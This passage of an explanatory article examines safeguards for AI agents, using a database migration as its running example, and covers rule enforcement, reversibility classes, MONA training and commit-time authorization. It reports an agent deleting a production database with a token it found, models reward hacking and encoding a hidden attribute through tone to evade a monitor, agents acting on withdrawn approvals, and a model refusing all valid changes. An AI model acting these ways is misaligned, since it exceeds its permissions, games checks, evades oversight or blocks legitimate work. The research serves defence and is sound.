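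The agents' locking table is far smaller. The migration agent is either idle or on one of six steps, and the billing agent is either idle or on one of four, which gives 35 combinations. A program could check them all almost instantly, although a check for deadlock would also have to include what each agent holds while it waits. The check assumes that each tool does only what its row in the table allows, which is the equivalent of the wiring assumption. If the copying tool could also write to the old database, the table would be wrong even if someone had checked it carefully.

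### How many rules software can enforce

A locking table is a fixed rule that ordinary software can enforce without a language model's judgment. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, estimated how many of the safety and security requirements for AI agents such rules could cover. They examined the requirements for an airline assistant, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records:

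| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Car | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93. Before cancelling a ticket, for example, the software can check that it belongs to the user who asked. The other five needed more complex methods, such as rules about the order of tool calls or tracking where information goes.

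The researchers themselves judged which requirements were enforceable, although they also wrote and tested most of the rules. The medical requirements came from language models, because the original set of medical tasks had no safety policy. Without the medical requirements, the enforceable share rises from 74% to 86%. All three agents have a narrow job and limited tools. Of the 80 sets of agent safety tests that the researchers reviewed, 61% had no stated requirements, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents had checkable rules that applied across tasks. The 74% is therefore good evidence about agents like the migration agent, but weak evidence about an agent that may do anything on a computer.

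Hong and colleagues also ran the agents with and without enforcement of the rules, using GPT-4o and GPT-5, two older OpenAI models. Without enforcement, agents broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 52% of runs on ordinary tasks, even though the prompt contained the full policy. The figure reached 78% when simulated users tried to manipulate the medical agent. Enforcement necessarily reduced these violations to zero, because the software blocked every call that broke a rule.

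The agents did not complete fewer tasks as a result. The car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 72%, while the airline assistant's changes were too small to be statistically reliable. The researchers suggest that a blocked agent can read the reason for the refusal and try a safer action.

Fixed rules can also enforce the order of steps. American Express's *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes a check that blocks a money transfer until the system has verified the customer's identity, validated the account and approved the transaction. The company reports no measurements. A similar rule for the migration could block the deletion until the traffic switch has succeeded.

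Hong and colleagues found no fixed rule for requirements about tone, invented information or common sense. They also classed some procedures as unenforceable, such as asking a customer for personal details before trip details, because they govern the conversation rather than a tool call. In the migration, software can check who receives the email in step 5, but a person or another model has to judge whether the text is accurate.

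### Whether a guardrail can be perfect

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that if an agent can submit any program, no guardrail can be both sound (blocking every dangerous program) and complete (blocking only dangerous programs). A program counts as dangerous here if it behaves exactly like a known dangerous program, even if it is written differently.

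A perfect guardrail would have to decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves like the dangerous one. But Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide a question about what programs compute unless the answer is the same for all of them. Suppose an agent submits a script that searches for a certain number and deletes the old database if it finds one. To predict whether the deletion will happen, the guardrail would have to determine whether the search will succeed, and no method can do that for every such search. It could block every script capable of deleting the database, but it would then also block scripts whose search never succeeds.

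This argument does not apply to a small fixed set of tools. Suppose the migration agent has only six tools, one for each step. Each accepts targets from a fixed list, always finishes within a time limit, and cannot run code supplied by the agent. The email tool sends only text that the reviewer has approved. The guardrail can then look up the tool, target and current step in a finite table instead of analysing a program. It can block exactly the calls that the table forbids, although the table itself could be wrong.

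Franco and Gershenson's other results support this distinction. They show that a list of approved tools is no longer reliable protection if it includes an interpreter such as Python, because the agent can pass it a dangerous program as data. Safety becomes decidable when an agent's memory, values and running time are bounded, provided that the guardrail can recognise a dangerous request. Predicting whether such an agent will ever make such a request can still take an impractical amount of computation, but a guardrail that checks each call as it arrives does not need to predict this.

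The company therefore has a reason to give the migration agent a dedicated copying tool instead of a command line, even though the agent will be less able to handle unexpected problems. If the agent must write its own scripts, the company can still use a sound guardrail that sometimes blocks harmless work. Railways accept the same trade-off when a broken wire keeps trains off an empty track.

Franco and Gershenson also prove that two agents can be safe separately but unsafe together. In their example, the first agent only sends a number, and the second does something dangerous only if it receives that number. Similarly, switching the traffic and writing charges are each acceptable alone but not at the same time. Both agents' requests therefore have to go through the same locking table, which may be hard to arrange if an outside contractor runs the billing agent with its own checks.

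## What early steps commit the agent to before the rest is reviewed

The locking table compares steps that run at the same time, so it cannot show how a step the agent finishes on Friday will affect steps the reviewer reads on Monday. Railway signalling is little help with this, because a train that stops at the end of its authority has usually changed only its own position, while an agent that stops at its limit may already have changed much more.

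Some effects are permanent, most obviously that of the email in step 5, but step 2 could also have one. If an outside company hosts the new database, copying the customer records there discloses them to that company, and deleting them later does not prove that nobody kept a copy.

Other steps remove options. Suppose the reviewer extends the limit to step 4 and the agent switches live traffic to the new database, so that new orders go only there. The company could switch back after five minutes and re-enter a few orders by hand, but after a week it would need a second migration in the opposite direction. A reviewer who finds a serious fault in the new database by then has far fewer ways to deal with it.

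A step that is harmless alone can also cause harm when combined with a later one. Suppose the copying tool skips customers marked as inactive. Nothing is lost while the old database exists, but step 6 would delete the only record of those customers. A reviewer who reads step 6 without checking step 2 would mistake it for an ordinary clean-up.

The important moment in each case is the commit point, the last moment when someone can still prevent an effect. An email reaches it when it is sent. In the case of the inactive customers, the commit point is the deletion, four steps after the mistake.

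### How researchers sort actions by reversibility

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

- **Idempotent (I):** The action changes nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file. (Programmers normally use the word for an action that has no further effect when repeated.)
- **Reversible (R):** Another action cancels it exactly, such as deleting a file the agent has just created.
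- **Compensable (K):** Nothing cancels it exactly, but a further action leaves things in an acceptable state, such as cancelling a booking for a fee.
- **Irreversible (X):** No compensation exists or it costs too much, such as after deleting unique data that has no backup.

They then define the reversibility ratio of a task T:

ρ(T) = (number of tools in class I or R) / (number of tools available)

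If the migration agent has one tool for each step, the tools for reading, copying and comparing belong to I or R, so the ratio is 3/6, or 0.5. If the agent has only the tools for steps 1 to 3, the ratio is 1.

Zhai and colleagues use the classes to work out what happens when a user changes a request halfway through. If the agent has already taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new request, correcting it always has a cost. If the conflicting action was irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new request, however capable its model is. Both results follow directly from the definitions. They also claim that a run of n steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions with an unavoidable cost, but this holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. The migration agent, for example, might call the copying tool dozens of times and the deletion tool once.

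They tested these ideas in 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. The agent used simulated tools to plan an event, arrange a trip or publish a report. After it had taken an action it could not exactly reverse, such as sending a proposal for an indoor dinner, the user asked for something that contradicted it, such as an outdoor barbecue. A language model then graded the outcome from 1 to 5. Agents that undid only the work from the conflicting action onwards scored 3.07 and discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps. Agents that started again from the beginning scored 3.17, a difference that could be due to chance, and discarded an average of 11.41 steps. By design, the tasks had eight harmless steps before the first conflict, so the saving would be smaller in a plan with an earlier irreversible step.

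The ratio itself predicted less than the theory suggests. The table compares the agents that undid part of their work with agents that knew about the changed request from the start:

| Reversibility ratio | Undid part of the work | Knew from the start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.70 | 3.89 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 3.06 | 3.83 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 2.84 | 3.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 2.92 | 3.36 | 0.44 |

The gap is smallest when every action is reversible, but it does not keep growing as the ratio falls. Timing had a clearer effect. In a simulation with a scripted stand-in for the language model, a changed request wasted no completed steps if it arrived before any compensable or irreversible action. If it arrived after all such actions, it wasted 2.10 steps with partial undoing and 7.67 with a full restart. This supports placing a limit just before the first commit point, which a reviewer can do without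 calculating a ratio.

A more cautious scheme comes from Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*. They declare a class for each tool in advance:

- **R0:** no effect
- **R1:** restorable
- **R2:** compensable at a bounded cost
- **R3:** hard to recover, for example because a person has to help
- **R4:** irreversible

An action counts as restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent has the authority to restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An unclassified tool counts as R4.

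Under the condition about authority, the migration's copying changes from R1 to R3 when step 2 ends. During the step, the agent can remove the records it has copied. It then loses its write access, and only someone else can remove them. Withdrawing access is still sensible, but the reviewer should know who would undo the copying if necessary.

Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberately disclosing information to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can later delete the message, because deleting it does not make anyone forget it. If an action triggers a notification as a side effect, they classify the underlying change and ignore the notification.

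Their registry covers 536 tools. Of the 203 that change something, 115 (57%) are in R4. These labels are drafts. To check them, one of the two researchers rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. Only 75 ratings (51%) matched the registry, and 67 of the 73 that didn't were higher than the registry's. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might notice a change and who could reverse it. The reviewer had helped write the scheme, so outsiders would probably agree even less.

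Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace the class with a score between 0 and 1. Before an agent changes anything, their software looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the change. A person has written down in advance how each tool can be undone, and each undoing step gets a score:

| How the undoing works | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the action exactly | w |
| The action is reversible while some condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
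| Another tool compensates for it at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here, w is the author's confidence in the entry. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the software blocks the action if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

The researchers tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six models and 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and business. Average task success, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved in 8 of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, four models improved by 0.11 to 0.18, while the two strongest did worse. On the shop tasks, five of the six models did worse, by as much as 0.24. There, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods that customers may have been entitled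 to.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with the score. In a separate test with one model, the researchers let the software recognise only exact reversals. The airline had none, so the software blocked nearly every change, yet the gain was 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 from the full scheme. The tests measured completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they cannot show whether the blocked actions were dangerous.

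Applied to the migration, the schemes would give roughly these results:

| Step | Four classes | R0 to R4 | POLAR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the structure | I | R0 | Not scored |
| 2. Copy the data | R | R1, or R3 once write access ends | Near 1 |
| 3. Compare the copies | I | R0 | Not scored |
| 4. Switch the traffic | K | R3 | Depends on the loss |
| 5. Email the customers | K | R4 | 0 |
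| 6. Delete the old database, with no backup | X | R4 | 0 |

The sources disagree most about the email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi consider it irreversible, and POLAR would give it zero because its effect is outside the system. Each view fits some emails. A correction largely repairs a message that gives the wrong date for the switch, but does little for one that reveals a customer's address to a stranger. The agent uses the same tool in both cases, so the reviewer has to read the text before deciding which class applies.

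The schemes also combine steps differently. The ratio for the whole migration is 0.5, which sounds moderately safe, whereas the weakest-step rule gives zero. The weakest step is the better guide for placing a limit, because an agent with 99 harmless tools and one that deletes the company's data still has a ratio of 0.99.

### The same deletion can be reversible or irreversible

All three schemes need correct information about the system in which the agent acts. In April 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and the cloud company that hosted the database gave separate accounts of the incident. The cloud company is called Railway but has nothing to do with trains.

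Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which the host published. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the account. It used the token to send a deletion request to the host's API, the interface through which programs give the host instructions. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that this single request deleted the database and all of its volume-level backups in nine seconds.

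Someone deleting the same data by hand in the host's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API carried out deletions immediately and irreversibly. It also deleted the backups' entries, which made the backups look unavailable. The host nevertheless recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS got all of its data back. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. The loss was apparently temporary, but the incident still disrupted the rental companies.

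The same deletion was reversible through the dashboard, seemed irreversible through the API, and turned out to be recoverable with the host's help. Afterwards, the host gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay and delayed the deletion of backups too. This made the commit point two days later without any change to the agent.

Waghmare and Sufi found a similar dependence on a smaller scale. They typed unsaved text into a plain text box in a web form, closed the tab and restored it. The text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text typed into a rich-text editor didn't come back in any of the three browsers.

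A reviewer therefore has to ask which route the agent will use to delete the old database and whether anyone has tried restoring one deleted that way. The delay also helps only if somebody notices in time. A 48-hour window to restore a database deleted at 20:00 on Friday would close on Sunday evening, before most people were back at work.

### A rule for placing the limit

A step's class shows whether someone can undo it. Whether the agent should take the step before the review is finished also depends on how likely the reviewer is to reject it and how much harm the delay would cause.

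Let p be the chance that the reviewer later rejects the work, U the cost of undoing it and W the cost of waiting for the review. If the agent waits, the cost is W whatever the reviewer decides. If it goes ahead, the cost is U when the reviewer rejects the work and nothing otherwise, so the average cost is p × U. The agent should therefore go ahead only if

p × U < W

Suppose there is a 10% chance of rejection, undoing the copy would take two hours, and waiting for the review would delay the agent by 30 minutes. If the agent goes ahead, it will spend an average of 0.1 × 120 = 12 minutes undoing the copy. This is less than the 30-minute delay, so the agent should start copying.

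The calculation treats a minute of waiting as equal to a minute of undoing. If nobody needs the result until Monday, waiting may do almost no harm. If the wait counts as 10 minutes of undoing instead of 30, the agent should wait.

U must also cover everything the agent has done since the last review. Suppose the agent does three pieces of work that would each take two hours to undo, and one rejection would apply to all three. Each passes the test separately, at 12 minutes against 30. Together they would take six hours to undo, an average loss of 36 minutes, so the agent should wait before finishing all three. If U covered only the latest step, the agent could get any amount of work past the rule by dividing it into small enough steps.

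For an irreversible step, U is the size of the permanent loss. If losing the old database would set the company back 2,000 hours of work, a 10% chance of rejection makes the average loss 200 hours, so the agent should wait. It should wait even if the chance is 1 in 1,000, because the average loss is still two hours. If nobody can estimate the loss, the agent cannot use the rule to justify going ahead.

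But some irreversible steps do little harm. If the agent sends a clumsy message to two colleagues who are helping with the migration, it cannot take the message back, but the harm may only be ten minutes spent explaining it. The average loss is then one minute. POLAR's results in the shop suggest what can go wrong when software blocks actions because they are irreversible, without accounting for how much harm they would do.

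A delayed deletion falls between these cases. With a 48-hour window, restoring the old database might take ten minutes, which would justify deleting it before the review is complete if the restoration were certain to work. But the possible loss is so large that even a 1% chance of failure brings the average loss to at least 0.1 × 0.01 × 2,000 hours, or two hours, so the agent should wait.

The hardest number to find is p, but the reviewer often doesn't need its exact value, because the rule is equivalent to p < W/U. For the copying, W/U is 30/120, or 25%, so the reviewer only has to judge whether the chance of rejection is clearly below 25%. The only relevant figure from practice is that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans. At that rate, the average time lost by copying early is about 47 minutes, so the agent should wait. The 39% figure probably overstates the risk, since a user may reject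 a plan for reasons that don't affect the early steps.

A company could use its own records instead. If reviewers have accepted n similar plans in a row, a standard rule of thumb puts the true rejection rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Twenty acceptances give an upper limit of about 15%, which is low enough for the copying. For the deletion, W/U is 0.5/2,000, or 1 in 4,000, so the company would need about 12,000 acceptances in a row. Few companies will ever have that evidence, so in practice a step that risks a large permanent loss has to wait for its review.

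With no records, the cautious choice is to assume rejection by setting p to 1. The agent may then go ahead only if undoing the work would take less time than waiting. Reading the old database's structure would pass this test, but a step that takes two hours to undo would not.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer judges the work as strictly as if the agent had waited. A reviewer who knows that a rejection will waste the morning's copying may approve a doubtful plan. The recorded rejection rate would then be low partly because the agent had been going ahead without waiting.

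### When harmless steps do harm together

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues warn in general terms in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that operations which each seem safe could combine in harmful ways that are difficult to prevent. They argue this without measuring how often it happens.

Leaking information is a common example. Reading customer records changes nothing, and sending an email may be routine, but an agent that reads the records and then sends an email can reveal them. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore classifies any later action that could send information out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

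Researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs to see where this rule would have required approval. In 29 runs, they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. The rule would have required approval before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that required approval before every change would have caught 18. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the rule would have led to 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. It would have caught the other 11 attacks because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since the address an agent requests can contain stolen data. The replay could not show what the agents would have done after a refusal, and 29 attacks on one model are too few to establish a general success rate.

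Such a rule works only for combinations that someone has thought of. Nobody would have written one in advance about a copying tool that skips inactive customers. The reviewer can partly address this problem by asking which earlier results each late step relies on. Before extending the limit to step 6, the reviewer should check again that the copy contains everything the deletion would destroy.

The problem is worse if the agent has learned to prepare such combinations. Many agents are trained through reinforcement learning, which strengthens the actions that lead to a high reward. A reward at the end also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it, so the model can learn to use an early step to make a later one score well. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking when the result is undesired and depends on at least two steps that would not have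 been enough separately.

Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, changes what the model learns from. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The two kinds of training aim to maximise different things:

- **Ordinary training:** the reward for this step plus the expected rewards for all later steps
- **MONA:** the reward for this step plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step looks for the future

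The agent can still take steps whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are worthwhile. It gains nothing from preparing a trick whose reward comes several steps later.

The researchers compared the two methods in three experiments. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. The overseer checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its programs passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower score during training but wrote better programs.

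In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. Ordinary training taught the model to signal the nationality through its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English instead of Welsh. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewritten text. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

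The last experiment used a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent could score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published data for a version trained with a neural network. The agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the more future steps the agent's training took into account, the more likely the agent was to block the camera.

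The first experiment has a close parallel in the migration. In step 3, the agent compares the two databases, and the reviewer uses the result to decide whether to permit step 4. If the agent designs the comparison, it could choose one that any copy would pass, such as counting the tables. A limit at step 3 would not prevent this, because the agent would stop there but still give the reviewer a convincing report. MONA would remove the reward for doing this, at least during training. A company that cannot retrain its agent can have someone else write the comparison.

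MONA limits how well an agent can perform. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. For this reason, they did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still mostly detect and correct.

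The method also fails if the overseer judges a step by its results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval of each rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made from it. The agent learned to slip the nationality past this copy and started cheating again. If the same holds for grants, which nobody has tested, a reviewer should judge an early step by what it does and why, and not approve a kind of step just because earlier plans that used it ended well.

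MONA also does not prevent a harmful act that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it and that it cannot do unacceptable damage on its own. Deleting a database takes one request, so it would need a separate safeguard.

A human overseer cannot judge every step of a long training run, so Heath tried replacing the overseer with simple learned models. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent, or one that had learned to block the camera again.

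## When permission goes stale before it is used

Permission can also become wrong after someone gives it but before anyone uses it. This happened on a railway near Norwich, in the east of England, on the night of 10 September 1874.

Trains in both directions shared a single track between Norwich and Brundall, so a mail train was waiting at Brundall for a late express to come through from Norwich. Catskill Archive's *Telegraphic Collisions*, which reproduces an 1879 chapter by Charles Francis Adams, describes how the night inspector at Norwich wrote a telegram telling Brundall to send the mail train without waiting, and left it unsigned in the telegraph office. The express then pulled in, and the inspector let it continue. When he remembered the telegram and ran back, the clerk had already sent it. Norwich then telegraphed Brundall to stop the mail train, but Brundall replied that it had gone.

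dvi-forensic's *140 years since Thorpe railway disaster* (2014), a reprint of a local newspaper article, gives the times. The clerk sent the telegram at 9.26 pm, the mail train left two minutes later, and the express left Norwich at 9.31. By then the mail train had been on its way for three minutes, and nobody could get a message to either driver. The trains met head-on at Thorpe at about 9.45. Railway Work, Life & Death project's *The Thorpe disaster at 150* (2024) counts 25 dead and 75 injured.

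The inspector, Alfred Cooper, said he had called out to cancel the telegram. The clerk, 18-year-old John Robson, said Cooper never recalled it, according to an 1874 newspaper report in Papers Past's *Great Railway Disaster*. The rules required Cooper's signature either way, and The Spectator reported that Robson admitted he should have obtained it. Other telegrams had probably gone wrong too. Great Eastern Railway Society's *The Official Report into the Fatal Collision near Norwich in 1874* (2014) describes an appendix listing the cancelled or irregular telegrams sent from Norwich over ten months.

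The telegram was unsigned, so it should never have counted as permission. Letting the express leave was a separate problem, because it was safe only while the mail train stayed at Brundall, and the mail train left at 9.28. Railways later dealt with both problems by using the electric token, which does not depend on anyone's memory. Software that runs AI agents still has both.

### Checking at the commit point

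Programmers call this kind of mistake a time-of-check to time-of-use error. A fact changes after someone checks it, but the program acts as if it hadn't. An agent in this position has stale authority, which means its permission was valid when the reviewer gave it, but the approval or the facts supporting it have since changed. This could happen in the migration if the reviewer approves the traffic switch on Friday and the agent makes it on Saturday night.

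One answer is to check permission whenever the agent calls a tool. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and argue for deciding on each action as it comes up instead of trusting the agent broadly from the start. But a tool call can take effect long after the agent makes it. If deletions are delayed by 48 hours and the reviewer withdraws approval the day after the agent requests one, a check at the time of the request would miss the withdrawal.

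*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, which Igor Santos-Grueiro first published in July 2026, therefore puts the last check at the commit point. The service that makes the effect permanent must find a complete, current justification for that exact effect. Santos-Grueiro calls this commit-time authorization. A justification has five parts:

| Part | What must be true at the commit point | Example for the traffic switch |
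|---|---|---|
| Live grant | Someone has approved this effect and has not withdrawn the approval | The reviewer's approval of step 4 |
| Current premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The two copies still match |
| Completed dependencies | Any work the effect relies on has finished | Step 3 is complete |
| Exact match | The request has the approved target, operation and content | This router, pointed at this new database |
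| Eligible path | The task making the request may still act | Nobody has cancelled the migration or replaced version 1 of the plan |

Every effect needs a grant and an exact match. The company decides which other parts apply. For example, an email to two colleagues might have no premises.

The information comes from whichever service is responsible for it. The approval service confirms that the grant is live, and the database confirms its current version. The agent can pass along a justification's reference number but cannot create or change the contents. For a justification J and an effect e, the condition is

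valid(J, e) = complete(J) ∧ trusted(J) ∧ coherent(J) ∧ live(J, e) ∧ current(J) ∧ ready(J) ∧ match(J, e) ∧ eligible(J)

Here, complete(J) means that J contains every required part exactly once, trusted(J) means that each part comes from the right service, and coherent(J) means that every part belongs to the same justification. The remaining five conditions correspond to the rows of the table. The service may then carry out the effect only if at least one justification passes:

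authorized(e) = there is a J such that valid(J, e)

The service must evaluate this formula and make the change in one indivisible operation, such as a single database transaction. This supplies the lock that was missing from Kim's comparison with railways. Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, also checks the justification shortly before this operation. It can then reject a hopeless request and explain what is wrong with it, but any approval at this stage is provisional.

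### Why the parts must belong together

The coherence condition may look like a technicality. Santos-Grueiro explains it with an agent that wants to change the status of a support ticket, whose version number goes up with every edit:

1. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which is now at version 8.
3. Someone gives approval 4 for version 8.
4. Someone withdraws approval 4. Approval 3 is still on file.

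| | Is the approval live? | Does it apply to the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, given at version 7 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4, given at version 8 | No | Yes |

A system that makes two separate checks looks for a live approval and for an approval for version 8. It finds both, so it changes the ticket, even though the only person who approved a change to version 8 has withdrawn that approval. Each check relied on a genuine, up-to-date record.

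The separate checks are not enough because they show only that each part holds under some justification, which may differ from part to part. Commit-time authorization requires a single justification under which every part holds. It rejects approval 3 because the ticket has changed and approval 4 because it is no longer live, and it does not let the system combine them.

The migration could go wrong in the same way. One reviewer compares the copies and approves the switch. New orders arrive, the agent copies them across, and a second reviewer approves the switch for the updated data. The second reviewer then notices damaged records and withdraws that approval. If the system checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the latest data, the first reviewer's approval will pass one check and the withdrawn approval will pass the other. The system will then switch the traffic to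 a database with known errors.

Santos-Grueiro found this kind of mixing only in cases constructed for the purpose, so it can happen but is not known to have caused any incidents. It may become more likely as companies spread approvals and data across more services.

Under this condition, if two people approve the same change to version 8 and one withdraws, the other approval is still enough for the change to go ahead. Santos-Grueiro counts this as an advantage, because a stale approval should not block work that someone else has properly authorised. A company that wants either reviewer to be able to stop the traffic switch must therefore write a policy that requires both approvals.

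### Approvals that never covered the action

To find out whether such problems occur in real products, Santos-Grueiro collected security advisories, which are public notices in which vendors describe faults. Seventeen met criteria that Santos-Grueiro had set before reading them. They covered Cursor, Claude Code and the open-source personal agent OpenClaw. The vendors had fixed all of the faults.

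In five cases, something changed after the approval. One OpenClaw user approved running a script, and the product would still run it after someone had rewritten it. In another case, the product carried out a queued action after the company had tightened its policy.

In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the product did. Cursor showed users a command but hid some of its arguments. Claude Code could install a plugin from a branch with the same name as the exact version the user had approved. OpenClaw could take an approval for one computer and use it on another. These faults are more like the unsigned telegram than the late express. Checking again at the last moment would fix them only if the check compared the approval with the exact action.

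The collection does not show how common either fault is. Thirteen of the seventeen advisories concern OpenClaw, and public advisories include only the faults that somebody found and reported. Vendors fixed each fault by adding a check on a particular fact, such as the script's contents, so a similar fault could remain wherever nobody has thought to add a check.

LangChain and OpenHands, two common toolkits for building agents, leave the recheck to whoever uses them. In the versions Santos-Grueiro examined, both carried out an approved call without rechecking the approval or the outside data. In one test, a person approved a write after the data behind it had changed, and LangChain ran it when the task resumed. All 28 such writes went through without valid authority. The language model could not have prevented this, because it had no turn between the change in the data and the write. When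 Santos-Grueiro added the full check, it blocked all 28.

### What agents do when an approval changes

The final check would matter less if agents reliably noticed that an approval had changed. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do with 18 tasks in which an agent read some data, prepared a change and wrote it to a service. The prompt told the agent to make the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent finished its first preparation or write, the test withdrew the approval, updated a record or altered something else.

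In the silent condition, the agent received no signal. In the notice condition, a message about the change arrived with the result of the preparation. In the third condition, the agent had a tool to look up the current status but had to decide to use it. The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete but the change unauthorised when there was no final check. Each figure is out of 36 unless otherwise noted.

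| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool available | Used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's API refused some of its requests as cybersecurity work, a category that also covers harmless security tasks. The API refused every run on three of the tasks and none on six others, so the remaining runs are not a random sample and Fable's figures are hard to compare with the rest.

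The silent results make the agents look more careless than they were. In 22 of the 36 runs, the change affected the approval or the agent's right to continue, and no tool in that condition could have revealed it, so any agent that finished the task did so without authority. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered the change by reading the data again or waiting for a process to finish. GPT still completed the task without authority in 8 of these runs, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 that its provider answered.

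Notices worked much better than the status tool for every model except GPT, which used the tool almost every time. The migration's reviewer should therefore have the system notify the agent when an approval is withdrawn, rather than rely on the agent to check. The notice still has to arrive before the agent sends the write. In 12 of its 15 failures with a notice, Qwen had sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it.

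Leaving the decision to the model can also stop legitimate work. In a separate test, the agent saw the result of a validity check and then chose whether to proceed. GPT committed only 4 of 215 changes that the check marked as invalid, but it also refused all 54 valid ones, with the explanation that it needed to check again, which the test did not allow. Sonnet committed none of the invalid changes and 22 of the 54 valid ones. Qwen committed 207 of the invalid changes and all of the valid ones, so it seems to have hardly used the result.

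With the full check in place, no unauthorised change went through. The design guaranteed this, because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. It is more useful to look at what agents did after a refusal. Each model had 108 protected runs in which something changed. In 66 of them, there was no legitimate way to continue, so the agent's only correct response was to stop. In the other 42, the agent could still continue legitimately, for example by reading the new version and preparing the change again. GPT found a legitimate way to continue in 30 of these 42 runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. All 13 of Fable's failures were requests that Anthropic's API had refused.

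Ordinary tests of agents can miss actions taken without current permission. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three customer service tasks from τ-bench, a common test that scores an agent by the final state of a database. When the approval disappeared just before the first change, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made the change anyway in all three runs, and the official scorer gave them full marks. Three tasks are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an agent can score full marks without having permission.

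### Publishing code after the approval has gone

A second experiment is closer to the migration, because the agents worked for a long time before the step that needed approval. Agents using OpenHands fixed old bugs in the Python library Requests, tested the result and published it. They had one approval for production, which is the version customers use, and another for staging, which is a version for trials. The release instructions gave a command for checking the approval and told the agents to publish to staging if they lost approval for production.

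In some runs, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it, without telling the agent. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each had four of these runs with no check on the approval, and all 12 ended with unauthorised code in production. The code passed its tests every time, so a reviewer looking only at quality would have found nothing wrong.

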